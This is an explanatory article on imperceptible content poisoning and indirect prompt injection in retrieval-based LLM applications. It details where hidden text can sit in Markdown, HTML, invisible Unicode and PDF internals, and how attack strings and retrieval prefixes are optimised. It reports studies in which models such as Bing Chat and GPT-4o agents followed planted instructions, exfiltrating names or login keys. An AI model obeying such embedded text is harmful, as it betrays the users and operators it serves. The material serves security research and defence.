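# Imperceptible content poisoning of LLM-integrated applications and trust in external content

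## What is imperceptible content poisoning, and how does outside text reach a language model?

Imperceptible content poisoning is an attack on software that relies on a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attacker alters a web page, PDF, email or office file so that people see nothing wrong with it, but a model that reads it does what the attacker wants, such as giving a wrong answer or sending a private file to a stranger. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues described the attack under this name in *Imperceptible Content Poisoning in LLM-Powered Applications* (2024), and researchers have since built versions for PDFs, Word documents, spreadsheets and slides.

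Suppose a user wants to install ColossalAI, an open-source library for training large AI models, and gives an AI assistant an installation guide to work from. The guide looks right, and a person who followed it would install the genuine program. The assistant's answer also looks right, but its download link leads to malware, because an attacker has hidden a short string of characters in the guide that doesn't show on screen but pushes the model towards the wrong link. *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (Zhang, Go and colleagues, 2024) reports this result from early experiments on ChatChat, a popular open-source question-answering program.

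ChatChat is an LLM-integrated application, meaning software that passes a user's request, often with outside material, to an LLM and uses the reply. The installation guide is external content, which is any text, file or image that the application reads but neither its developer nor its user wrote. The human view is what a person sees when they open the guide normally. The model view is the text or image that the model receives from the guide, and here it differs from the human view by one string.

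The human view has to be defined, because what people see depends on who is looking and which software they use. Li (2026), in *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, defines it as what a particular program displays by default, since Microsoft Office and LibreOffice may show the same file differently. The definition also assumes a reader who neither reveals hidden text nor opens the underlying markup. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues note in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) that the word "hidden" also depends on the viewer. Browsers don't display the comments in a page's source code, so an instruction in a comment is hidden from most people, who read only the page, but visible to anyone reading the source.

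### From a document to an answer

The ColossalAI attack works through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches relevant passages from a document store and adds them to the model's input. Developers use RAG because a model's training does not cover last week's news or a company's internal files.

The process starts with extraction, in which a program called an extractor turns a file into text for the model. A PDF or Word file contains text, fonts, positions and display rules. An extractor's developer must decide which parts of the file to read, whether to apply display rules such as number formats, and how to order text scattered over a page. The makers of Office programs made these decisions in their own way, so the extracted text can differ from what those programs display. Li calls such a difference an extraction divergence. An application can avoid the extractor by turning each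 page into an image for a model that handles images, but text extraction is the dominant approach, and Li puts its cost at roughly a hundredth of the cost of using images. Users do not ordinarily see the extracted text, as Liu and Ming point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026), so they cannot compare it with the page.

A splitter then cuts the text into chunks, the short passages that go into the store. Some splitters cut at section headings, while others cut at a fixed length and let neighbouring chunks overlap to preserve context around each cut. OpenAI's *File search*, the documentation for a ready-made retrieval tool, lists a default of 800 tokens per chunk with an overlap of 400. (A token is a word or part of one, and 800 tokens make roughly 600 English words.) At those settings, nearly every sentence of a long document appears in two chunks. Chunking matters to an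 attacker because a planted string has no effect unless the application retrieves a chunk that contains it. The surest way to get the string retrieved is to place it in the same chunk as the facts people ask about.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers (256 of them by default in OpenAI's tool), in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question arrives, the embedding model converts the question too, and the application looks for the chunks whose vectors are most like it. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks on RAG, write the step like this:

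R(q, D) = Topₖ { σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)) : i = 1, …, N }

Here q is the question, D is a store of N documents (in practice, chunks), E is the embedding model, and σ measures the similarity of two vectors, for instance by the cosine of the angle between them. Topₖ keeps the k best matches. The score depends only on the text of the question and the text of the chunk, not on who wrote the chunk or whether it is true. Commercial tools add refinements (OpenAI's also rewrites the question, searches by keyword and re-sorts the results), but these are also meant to find relevant text.

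In the last step, the application assembles the prompt from a template, a form with blanks that typically contains a description of the task, then the retrieved chunks, then the user's question. The application fills in the blanks and sends the whole text to the model, which writes the answer. Tran and colleagues write this answer as y = F(q, R(q, D), P), where F is the model, q the question, R(q, D) the retrieved evidence and P the developer's instructions. The model receives the question, evidence and instructions as one long piece of text, although the formula lists them separately.

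These steps can run without anyone reviewing them. OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide explains that adding a file to a store automatically chunks, embeds and indexes it. Many applications skip the middle steps. A chatbot may pass a short upload to the model whole, and an agent (an LLM application that takes actions, such as running commands or sending email) may fetch web pages as it works. These applications still extract and assemble text in some form, which is enough for a poisoned page to reach the model.

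### One undivided sequence

An LLM generates text by repeatedly computing which token is likely to come next in a sequence and adding one. The developer's instructions, the user's question and the text of a stranger's web page are all part of that sequence. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) traces many of the security weaknesses of LLM applications to the lack of separate channels for instructions and data, which lets an attacker put instructions in the data.

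NIST likens the flaw behind prompt injection to the one behind SQL injection, a nearly thirty-year-old attack in which someone types a database command into a form field, such as one for a surname, and the database runs it. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the comparison is harmful. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, he objects mainly to its suggestion that a similar fix would work. Databases treat commands and values differently, so a developer can mark the surname as a value and the database will never run it as a command. An LLM has no such distinction to enforce, because it only predicts the next token. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has, and that developers should plan for some attacks to get through.

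Developers wrap each part of the input in markers that label its role, and they train models to rank the roles. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat material from tools, such as a fetched web page, as information and not as instructions. But models do not keep to these labels. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained classifiers on a model's internal activity while it processed identical text under different role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the internal activity matched the role that the text imitated, whatever the marker said. A command on a web page that sounded like a user was represented as user text, so an attacker could exploit the confusion through writing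 style without controlling the markers. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

### Kinds of injection and poisoning

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. At first it mostly meant direct injection, in which the person using an application types instructions that override the developer's. Such a user attacks only their own session. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user places instructions to the model in external content. One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in the comments of their own test pages, where a visitor would not see them, and Bing Chat followed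 them. In one session it persuaded a user posing as a journalist to give a name, then offered a link designed to send the name to the attacker. Bing Chat would end a conversation when a user typed certain forbidden prompts, but it accepted the same prompts when they came from a page.

Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways such text arrives. An attacker can leave it on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to an assistant that reads the inbox, or trick users into pasting it in. In David C's example, a recruiter's software uses a model to score CVs, and one applicant adds a line of hidden text to their CV instructing the model to approve them.

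Indirect injection and imperceptible poisoning overlap, but each can occur without the other. Chang and colleagues classified six publicly documented injection attacks on real products, and in five of them the injected text was visible to anyone who looked. They picked the six for variety, so the proportion is weak evidence about attacks in general. A document can also mislead a model imperceptibly without containing any instructions.

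Another kind of poisoning uses false facts. The attacker adds documents that state something untrue, and the model repeats it because it uses the retrieved text as evidence. Tran and colleagues call this corpus poisoning. It needs no hidden text, and a case from February 2026 closely resembles the ColossalAI one. A user searched Bing for a Windows version of OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI assistant, and Bing's AI suggestion linked to a newly created page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The installer there was fake and infected the computer with password-stealing programs. Huntress, the security company that investigated, found in *Malware, from the Outside!* that hosting the malware on GitHub had been enough to get it recommended. Everything on the page was visible, and some of it would have worried an experienced reader, such as an install command for Macs that fetched its program from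 an unrelated account. But IT Brew's *New vulnerability in open-source repositories uses fake OpenClaw install to attack* (2026) notes of the same case that people trying to keep up with new software may turn to unproven packages that look legitimate.

Training data poisoning is a different problem from content poisoning. NIST distinguishes attacks that happen while a model is being trained from those that happen when people are using it. Someone who poisons training data plants material where developers will collect it, and the damage ends up in the model and every application built on it. Content poisoning doesn't change the model, so the next answer is normally fine once the bad page is gone. Applications with memory are an exception. In one case that Chang and colleagues describe, a document about Albert Einstein caused Microsoft 365 Copilot to save a malicious rule, which influenced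 later conversations unrelated to the document.

### What the attacker controls, and who is harmed

A threat model states what an attacker can and cannot do. For content poisoning, Li assumes an attacker who controls one file and nothing else, as do Liu and Ming. The attacker cannot alter the model, the system prompt or the extractor, and does not choose the user's request, which may be as plain as "summarize this document". The attacker also does not need to break into anything, because the file is valid, opens normally and travels by ordinary routes such as an email attachment, a shared drive or a site that offers free templates. It helps to guess how the target will process the file, which is easier than it sounds because many developers build on the same few toolkits. Zhang and colleagues studied LangChain for that reason, as it was the most popular toolkit at the time.

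Liu and Ming define precisely what the attacker breaks. Let V(D) be the set of claims a person can see in document D, and Xₑ(D) the set that extractor e passes to the model. The extraction is sound if Xₑ(D) contains no material claim that V(D) lacks or contradicts. It is complete if Xₑ(D) leaves out nothing from V(D) that would change the result of the task. The word "material" is needed because extractors routinely drop page numbers and mangle footnotes, and these errors matter only when they change the answer.

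The person who asked the question can be a victim, like the user with the wrong download link. Someone who compares the document with the answer line by line has a fair chance of catching the discrepancy, but Li argues that the attack does not have to fool that person. The risk is greatest when one person inspects the file and another acts on the model's output, as when a colleague approves a report and a manager reads only the summary. A poisoned file in a company's shared store can affect the answers given to people who never knew the file existed. Greshake and colleagues also point to systems that run with little oversight, such as an email assistant that reads and replies on its own, where nobody may be checking either the incoming text or the model's output.

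To decide which content to trust, and for what, a defender therefore has to ask three separate questions about any passage an application reads. The first is fidelity, or whether the model read what the person saw, which it did not in the case of the ColossalAI guide. The second is authority, or whether the model may follow instructions in the passage. This depends on the user's request as well as the source. In an example from Chang and colleagues, "Send the completed report to the address below" is only content if the user wanted a summary, but it is a legitimate command if the user asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions. The third is credibility, or whether the passage is true. The fake OpenClaw page was false, even though it showed people and software the same thing.

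## How did the first studies turn an ordinary-looking document into a misleading one?

The poisoned ColossalAI guide comes from a paper that a group based mostly at Tsinghua University presented in 2024 at FSE, a software engineering conference. The group presented a larger study that October at ASE, also a software engineering conference. In the FSE paper, Zhang and colleagues first studied the LangChain toolkit to find where in a document a hidden string would reach the model. They then used the model's internal calculations to search for a string that would change the answer.

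### Getting a hidden string to the model

Three parts of a LangChain application help the attacker: the extractor (which the paper calls a document parser), the text splitter and the prompt template.

The extractor matters because it can pass on parts of a PDF, HTML or Markdown file that never appear on screen when the file is rendered for a person to read. In Markdown, a simple format common in software documentation, an author can, for example, name the programming language on the opening line of a code block so that the viewer colours the code correctly. Any further text on that line stays hidden and does not affect the colours, but the extractor still passes it on. Zhang and colleagues hid the ColossalAI string there. PDFs and web pages have other hiding places, such as transparent elements.

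The splitter determines whether the string ends up in the same chunk as the download link. If it cuts at section headings, the attacker only has to put the string in the same section as the link. If it cuts at a fixed length, the string is more likely to share a chunk with the link the closer it is to it.

Suppose each chunk is 1,000 characters long and overlaps the next by 200. A new chunk then begins every 800 characters, so the chunks cover characters 1 to 1,000, 801 to 1,800, 1,601 to 2,600 and so on. A 200-character span that starts at character 800 ends at 999, just inside the first chunk. If it starts one character later, it falls inside the second. In general, a span of L characters that begins r characters into a chunk fits if

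r + L ≤ 1,000.

The next chunk has begun by the time r reaches 800, so r never needs to exceed 799, and a span of 200 characters fits wherever it starts. Longer spans fit only from some starting positions. A span of 600 characters, for example, fits only when r is 400 or less, which happens about half the time.

The span has to hold both the hidden string and the fact. The strings in the FSE paper averaged about 30 tokens, or very roughly 120 characters, which would leave 80 characters for the link and any gap between them. This is tight but feasible because the attacker chooses where to put the string. OpenAI's default overlap is larger. It preserves context by keeping any span of up to 400 tokens whole in at least one chunk, so it also keeps a planted string together with a target within that span.

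An attacker can use the prompt template to see what text will surround the string. LangChain supplies ready-made templates, which developers use as they are or adapt. By combining the template with a guess at the user's question and the chunk that question should retrieve, the attacker can reconstruct roughly the whole text the model will receive, then test strings on a private copy of the model before publishing anything.

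### Searching for the string

The attacker could hide an ordinary English instruction at this point, as Greshake and colleagues did on their test pages. Zhang and colleagues instead looked for a sequence of tokens that pushes the model towards a chosen answer without telling it to do anything. They argued that such a sequence is shorter and that filters designed to catch instructions would miss it.

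They began with the answer they wanted. This was usually the model's normal answer with one essential detail changed, such as the download link. The search then ran in rounds:

1. Insert the current string into the rebuilt request and let the model answer.
2. Stop if the essential detail in the answer matches the target. The rest of the wording may differ.
3. Otherwise, compute a loss, a number that is high when the model is unlikely to produce the target answer.
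4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the string, which indicates which changes of token should reduce the loss.
5. Make 32 new strings, each with one randomly chosen token replaced under the guidance of the gradient, and carry a string with a lower loss into the next round.

Because tokens cannot be adjusted by small amounts, the gradient only estimates the effect of a change, so the search also has to test the candidates. The average search took 136 rounds and tested about 4,300 candidate strings.

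The loss needed some care. The standard choice is cross-entropy. For each token of the target answer, take the probability that the model gives it, take the negative logarithm of that probability, and average the results over the answer. But the answers in these experiments ran to about 136 tokens, and a link takes up only a few of them. A search that minimises the plain average can make good progress by making the harmless words more likely while the model goes on giving the correct link. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted the crucial words a second time:

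loss = (1 − w) × cross-entropy over the whole answer + w × cross-entropy over the crucial words

Here w, between 0 and 1, sets how much extra weight the crucial words get. In an invented example, 5 tokens of a 100-token answer make up the false link. The current string gives each ordinary token a probability of 0.80 and each link token 0.01. Candidate A raises the probability of the ordinary tokens, and candidate B raises that of the link tokens.

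| String | Probability of each ordinary token | Probability of each link token | Cross-entropy, whole answer | Cross-entropy, link only | Loss with w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 4.61 | 2.52 |
| Candidate A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 4.61 | 2.47 |
| Candidate B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 3.00 | 1.68 |

Candidate A is better than B when the loss covers only the whole answer (0.33 against 0.36), although A does not make the false link more likely. B is clearly better under the weighted loss.

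### What the experiments found

For the FSE paper, Zhang and colleagues collected 30 documents, a mix of software installation instructions and medication guides. They attacked three open models: Mistral 7B and the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They ran each model at two temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses words. The attack succeeded in 88.33% of cases on average, ranging from 83% to 93%. The hidden string made up about 5% of the text the model received.

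The attack succeeded more often on the larger Llama model than on the smaller one or the third model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the attack strings sometimes disrupt a small model so much that its answer is unrelated to the question, which doesn't help an attacker who wants a plausible answer with one wrong detail.

An attacker who guesses the template wrongly does worse. Zhang and colleagues put the strings that had worked into a quite different template, which placed the question before the document instead of after it and had no opening description of the task. On average, 56.56% still worked. The percentages for the individual models correspond to 45 of 80 strings. Zhang and colleagues left the question unchanged because they found it hard to measure changes to it objectively, so the figure is little evidence of how well the strings work when a user words the same request differently.

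They then tried whole documents on ChatChat, running on Mistral 7B.

| Format | Documents | String reached the model | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF | 14 | 12 | 10 |
| Markdown | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| HTML | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 30 | 26 | 20 |

In four of the ten failures, the hidden string interfered with retrieval, so the application did not fetch the relevant passage. The embedding model encodes the string along with the rest of the chunk, and a run of odd tokens can make the chunk's embedding less similar to the question's. In the other six, the string reached the model but did not work, perhaps because ChatChat had decoded some unusual characters differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher success rate for PDFs to easier injection, but one more success among the HTML files would have put HTML ahead.

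In the ASE paper, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack more broadly and got similar results. They report an average success rate of 89.60% across five models, and in four popular applications the attack succeeded on 72.00% of the content they tried. They also found existing defences ineffective. They published their code with instructions for reproducing the evaluation on real documents from the internet. In both papers, the success rate was around 20 percentage points lower in a complete application than in tests of the model alone.

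These results show that the attack is possible, but they are weak evidence of how often it would work now. Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023 and were small even then. The search in the FSE paper also needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it, to compute a gradient. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, but companies such as OpenAI and Google keep those of their leading models private. Zhang and colleagues left attacks on closed models to future work, which they expected to involve finding strings on an open model and trying them on a closed one.

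The sample was also small. With 20 successes in 30 documents, a 95% confidence interval for the ChatChat rate runs from roughly 49% to 81%, and that range doesn't account for whether installation and medication guides are typical documents. The FSE paper called its experiments preliminary, and the conference profile of Binqi Zeng, one of its authors, lists it in a track named "Ideas, Visions and Reflections".

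### Does poison survive a realistic retrieval system?

In the FSE paper's scenario, the user gives the poisoned guide to the application, so the guide's chunks compete mainly with one another. An attacker targeting people through a company's document store or a large collection of web pages has a harder task, because the poisoned chunk must outrank passages from thousands or millions of other documents. The attacker also may not know the chunk size or the wording of the question.

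*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) explains why many attacks fail under these conditions. Their designers tuned a whole document to resemble the expected question, but the application splits the document into chunks and scores those instead. Each chunk carries only part of the wording that made the document a good match, and even the best chunk may score too low. Many applications also use a reranker, a second model that compares the retrieved chunks with the question again and keeps only the top few. The reranker may drop a chunk that barely passed the first search.

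In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage and then found a way around it. They tested four earlier attacks on a system that split documents into 128-token chunks and gave the model the best three for each question. The strongest attack, AuthChain, made Llama 3 8B give the chosen wrong answer to 54% of a set of questions about Harry Potter. AuthChain's poisoned passages averaged 115 words, or about 150 tokens, so a typical one could not fit into a single chunk. Joint-GCG, one of the weaker attacks, uses gradients to choose tokens and is the closest of the four to Zhang and colleagues' method.

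Confundo generates short, readable passages that assert a false answer to a question. Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write them. They rewarded it when a passage resembled the question, when a stand-in model repeated the false answer, when both results held for rephrased questions, and when the text was fluent. Because documents may be split into chunks, they also cut each passage at a random point during training and scored whichever half worked better, so the model learned to write passages that still work after being split. The paper's example states the false answer three times in 20 words.

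On the same Harry Potter questions, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time with passages averaging 31 words. When Hu and colleagues removed the training for realistic pipelines, the system still retrieved a poisoned chunk for 91% of questions, but the success rate fell to about 60%. So a fragment can resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved and still lack the part that changes the answer. Adding a reranker only reduced Confundo's success rate to 78%.

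The FSE paper did not test what happens when users reword the question. In later tests, rewording made the four earlier attacks 40–50% less effective, while Confundo lost 7%. Strings tuned to one exact request would probably lose effectiveness too.

Confundo also works without access to the target system, including its model's weights, and the attacker cannot even send it test questions. Hu and colleagues trained against a stand-in model with 0.6 billion parameters, and the passages then worked 86–92% of the time on a range of answering models that included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Confundo's passages are plain false statements, so this result doesn't show that a capable model is as easy to steer with odd tokens as Llama 2 was. Some of the questions also ask about a moment in a story, such as which team has the ball in a match. The model can't answer those from general knowledge and has little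 to go on except the text it retrieves.

An attacker can also hide readable passages from anyone who opens the document. Hu and colleagues built a homepage for an invented academic and hid Confundo passages in its source code, so that it looked identical to the clean version. A question-answering system could correctly answer 40 questions about the academic when built on the clean page, but only 2 when built on the poisoned one. They present this as a way for website owners to punish companies that copy their pages without permission, but an attacker could use it equally well to spoil a page that other people rely on.

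### Getting instructions retrieved

A retrieval system is more likely to find a false answer to a question than an instruction to send someone a file, because the false answer naturally resembles the question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (USENIX Security 2026), Chang, Bao and colleagues point out that most earlier tests of indirect prompt injection skipped this problem by placing the malicious text directly in front of the model. They put the text into 11 standard collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents, and ran 100 ordinary queries on each. Without special preparation, the malicious text never appeared among the top five results.

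Their solution was to split the text in two. One part carries the instruction, and the other is a short prefix whose only purpose is to get the whole thing retrieved. If x is the prefix, d the instruction, q the user's query, E the embedding model and sim the cosine similarity, the attacker looks for an x that maximises

f(x) = sim(E(q), E(x + d)),

where x + d means the prefix followed by the instruction. The text gets into the top five if f(x) is higher than the score of the fifth-best genuine document.

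The search needs no gradient. In each round, it draws 5,000 random ten-token prefixes, gets their vectors from the embedding model, keeps the best-scoring fifth, and makes the tokens in those prefixes more likely in the next draw. Thirty rounds take 150,000 calls to the embedding model, which cost about $0.21 per target query with OpenAI's small model. On seven of the collections, prefixes of five to ten tokens got the text retrieved almost every time. On two harder collections, prefixes of about 15 tokens typically succeeded more than 80% of the time.

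The size of a collection made no clear difference to whether an attack succeeded. Attacks were more likely to fail when the collection already held several genuine documents that closely matched the query. In MS MARCO, the largest collection, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the query of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded. By this measure, a company's document store is most exposed on subjects it covers badly, where a planted text has few relevant documents to outrank.

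The attacker needs a good idea of which embedding model the target uses. Prefixes built for one of seven other models got the text retrieved by OpenAI's model at most 30% of the time, compared with 90% for prefixes built for it directly. When Chang, Bao and colleagues moved a prefix from the start of the text to 20 tokens in, it stopped working almost entirely on OpenAI's model but remained effective on most of the others. They inserted each malicious text as a single item, so no splitter could cut it or push the prefix into the middle of a chunk, and they did not test rerankers or searches that combine vectors with keywords. Their near-perfect retrieval rates are therefore probably too high for systems that use splitters, rerankers or combined search, and Confundo's results are better evidence on chunking.

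Retrieval also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the malicious instructions. In tests on a real archive of company emails, Chang, Bao and colleagues planted one malicious email for each of ten common questions. A single agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, retrieved the email practically every time but ran its malicious code only 2–4% of the time. When a team of GPT-4o agents divided up the same kind of work, the best version of the attack got the code to run in 80% of trials, and the code sent the user's private login keys to the attacker. Chang, Bao and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the code received it from another agent and never saw the email or the user's question, so it had little information that could reveal the attack.

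## Where can text hide from a reader but not from a model?

Browsers and PDF viewers apply rules about colour, size and position when they display a page. Most extractors skip many of these rules, so text that a skipped rule would have hidden can reach the model. One hiding place is the opening line of a Markdown code block, where Zhang and colleagues put the ColossalAI string. Web pages and PDFs have many more, and Li found similar ones in Office files.

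### Web pages

A browser builds a page from HTML, which holds the text, and CSS, which holds most of the styling. Web designers have ordinary reasons to hide text, for example in a menu that opens only when clicked. A simple extractor keeps the text between the HTML tags but doesn't apply the CSS, so text that the CSS hides comes out like any other text.

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026), who runs a system of AI agents at home, tested this on a fake council page about bin collections. The page listed the collection days and the prices, which were £52 a year and £40 for a second bin. Saxton added six instructions to any AI that read the page. One was to email configuration files to an outside address, another was to run a command, and another was to tell the user that the subscription was free.

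| Where Saxton put an instruction | Could a visitor see it? | Did it reach the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Comment in the HTML | No | No |
| Alternative text of an image | No | No |
| Block styled not to display | No | Yes |
| White text on a white background | No | Yes |
| Element one pixel in size | No | Yes |
| Note addressed to AI assistants | Yes | Yes |

The extractor dropped the instructions in the comment and the alternative text (a description of an image for people who cannot see it) because neither counts as page text. The other four instructions came through looking the same as the collection days. One of those four, the note to AI assistants, was visible to anyone, so three of the five hidden instructions got through.

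Saxton then asked about the bins in three ways: from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. Each time the model gave the right price and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and carried out none of them. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents and found none. The extractor had let the instructions through, and only the model's refusal to follow them prevented harm. Saxton doesn't count on the model refusing again if the page is worded differently, because nothing forces it to refuse.

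Comments and metadata reach the model when an application passes on the raw HTML. In *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs*, Verma and Yadav (2025) tested two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 9B, on 140 web pages, each poisoned with a single instruction in one of eight places. They gave the models the HTML and visible text of each page and asked for a one-paragraph summary. They judged by hand that the instruction had affected 41 of Llama's summaries (29%) and 22 of Gemma's (16%). In one case, an instruction in the page's description tag, which search engines read but visitors don't see, led a model to summarise customer reviews in the voice of a pirate.

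Description tags account for 23 of the 63 successes, comments and fully transparent text for 19 each, and hidden scripts for the other two. Blocks styled not to display produced no successes, although the models received them. Verma and Yadav chose the hiding place for each page at random and the numbers are small, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) found prompts on real websites in comments, description tags and alternative text. It also points out that messaging apps copy some tags into link previews, so an instruction could reach a model that never opens the page.

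An extractor that applied the CSS would still fail to detect some hidden text. *PhantomLint* (2025) gives the example of an image placed over text. The text has a normal colour and size and no CSS rule hides it, so a program would have to work out the page's layout to discover that nobody can see it.

### Invisible characters

The Unicode standard assigns the numbers that computers use to store letters, digits and symbols. It also includes characters that control how text behaves and have no shape of their own. The zero-width joiner, for instance, merges several emoji into one and helps form letters in some Indian scripts. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of 235 control and formatting characters left no visible trace when tested in a terminal, a text document and a CSV file. Some of the 130 may show up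 as symbols or gaps in other programs.

These invisible characters still reach the model because a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, processes characters' numeric codes rather than their shapes on the screen. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) gives the example of a three-word database command that normally becomes three tokens. Replacing the spaces with zero-width characters produces five tokens, and a filter that looks for the original three in a row no longer finds them.

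An attacker can also spell out a message in invisible characters. Unicode's Tags characters, intended for labelling text, include an invisible counterpart for each English letter, digit and common punctuation mark, according to the security company Trend Micro. Some tokenizers turn these into tokens that let a model work out the message. Another method writes each letter as eight binary digits, using one zero-width character for 0 and another for 1, so a 12-character instruction becomes 96 invisible characters. Invisible characters are part of the text, so they usually come along when someone copies a paragraph into an email, while a block styled not to display stays behind.

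Getting a message to the model this way is easier than getting the model to act on it. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic trivia questions that contained an invisible instruction to give a different answer, and graded 8,308 replies. With no hint and no tools, no model followed the instruction more than 1.1% of the time. When the models could run Python code, which they could use to decode the characters, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%. It reached 98–100% for the most susceptible combinations of model and encoding, but only when the system prompt also pointed out the hidden characters, with or without explaining the encoding. Someone who controls only a web page cannot write in the system prompt, so the low figures are the better guide to content poisoning.

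The models also differed in which encodings they could decode. With the Python tool and a hint, Claude Opus 4 followed every message in Tags. GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those, but it followed about 70% of the zero-width messages. Graves, who did not inspect the companies' tokenizers, suggests that they split the characters differently. Some older models needed less help. Trend Micro, which sells a filter for such text, reported that a standard test with Tags succeeded 87.5% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024.

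### A test of five data loaders

A RAG application normally reads files through a data loader, which extracts their text and passes it to the splitter. *The Hidden Threat in Plain Text* (Castagnaro, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 hiding techniques on five popular loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files. The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios.

The techniques fall into two groups. Injection adds text that a person can't see, for example by making it transparent or giving it a size of zero. Obfuscation changes the characters behind the visible words but leaves the page looking the same or nearly the same. The study's published code, which Pajola describes in *PhantomText Toolkit*, does this with zero-width characters, added accents, characters that reverse the direction of text, and letters from other alphabets. A Cyrillic "а" looks just like a Latin "a" but has a different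 character code. A model may then fail to recognise a name that any reader can see, so obfuscation can hide a fact from the model without adding a false one.

The 74.4% pools very different techniques, formats and loaders, so it doesn't show how likely an attack is to succeed with any one of them. It also covers only the loading stage, before a model answers. Castagnaro and colleagues also attacked six complete RAG systems, including Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants, and report high success rates there too.

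### Why a PDF can show one word and yield another

A PDF page is a list of drawing commands. A command that puts text on the page contains character codes, and each code selects a shape from a font. The viewer draws the shape at the given position without having to identify the letter it represents, so a font could assign the shape of an R to any code.

An extractor has to do the reverse and find a letter for each code, and it does so without looking at the shapes. Liu and Ming set out the order in which the PDF standard tells it to look:

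1. Use the font's ToUnicode table, if there is one, which lists the text that each code stands for.
2. If there is no such table, use the names that the font gives its shapes.
3. If there are no names either, treat the code itself as a Unicode number.

The standard does not require the extracted text to match the shapes on the page. This separation is deliberate, since it lets people search and copy text set in unusual fonts and helps screen readers. It became a security problem when applications began giving the extracted text to models while people still judged the document by how its pages look.

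Liu and Ming call a file that exploits this a split-view PDF. To search systematically for possible exploits, they started from a machine-readable version of the PDF standard and used an LLM to suggest places where two programs might reasonably disagree. They then generated files for 532 groups of variations and ran them through open-source PDF software. The programs disagreed about 154 of the groups, and in 72 the extracted text differed. Merging those with the same cause left 25 extraction gaps, of which 14 had no counterpart in the earlier work on PDFs and LLMs that Liu and Ming surveyed. They sort the gaps into four families.

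**Semantic overrides** (3 gaps) give the extractor a different text from the one on the page. Suppose a report's file contains a command to draw the word SAFE. An attacker can enclose that command in a label called ActualText and set the label to FRAUD. The label states what the enclosed text is supposed to be, and it exists for accessibility and for copying and pasting. It does not affect appearance, so the page still shows SAFE. An extractor that supports the label returns FRAUD instead, and the model receives that word. A filter for invisible text has nothing to remove, because the page contains none.

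The ToUnicode table allows a broader substitution. If an attacker changes it so that the code that draws R maps to A, every R in that font still looks like an R but is extracted as an A.

**Hidden semantic injection** (11 gaps) adds text that the page does not show. An attacker can make the text white, transparent or tiny, place it beyond the edge of the page, cover it with a shape, or put it on a layer that is switched off. PDF also has a drawing mode that paints nothing, which scanning software commonly uses to lay searchable text over the picture of a page. Another mode uses the outlines of letters only as a stencil for later drawing. The character codes remain in the file in all these cases, and an extractor that doesn't track the drawing state returns them.

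**Reading-order splits** (3 gaps) are possible because a PDF can draw its text in any order. For example, a table might list pumps in the left column and their condition in the right: pump 1 safe, pump 2 unsafe, pump 3 safe. A person reads across the rows. If the file draws the left column first, an extractor that follows the order of the drawing commands returns "pump 1, pump 2, pump 3, safe, unsafe, safe". The model receives every word, but the text no longer pairs each pump with its condition. Other extractors work out the order from the positions on the page and may recover the rows correctly.

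**Font-decoding splits** (8 gaps) use fonts with missing or misleading information. A viewer can usually still draw such a font, but an extractor has to identify the characters by heuristics, which differ between extractors. In one of Liu and Ming's files, the page shows ABC, but an extractor that relies on the names of the shapes returns CAB. In another, removing one field makes some extractors read the codes in pairs, which turns English letters into Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

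The SAFE and FRAUD file breaks both of the conditions that Liu and Ming set for extraction. The extraction is unsound because the extracted text contains a claim that contradicts the page, and incomplete because the claim on the page is missing. A hidden paragraph breaks only soundness. Liu and Ming apply the same conditions to the model's answer, M(D, q), for a document D and a request q. They count a claim as material if it changes the facts in a summary or the answer to a question. A model that reads a hidden paragraph and only warns the user about it has therefore not failed, although the extractor has.

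### How far the gaps reach

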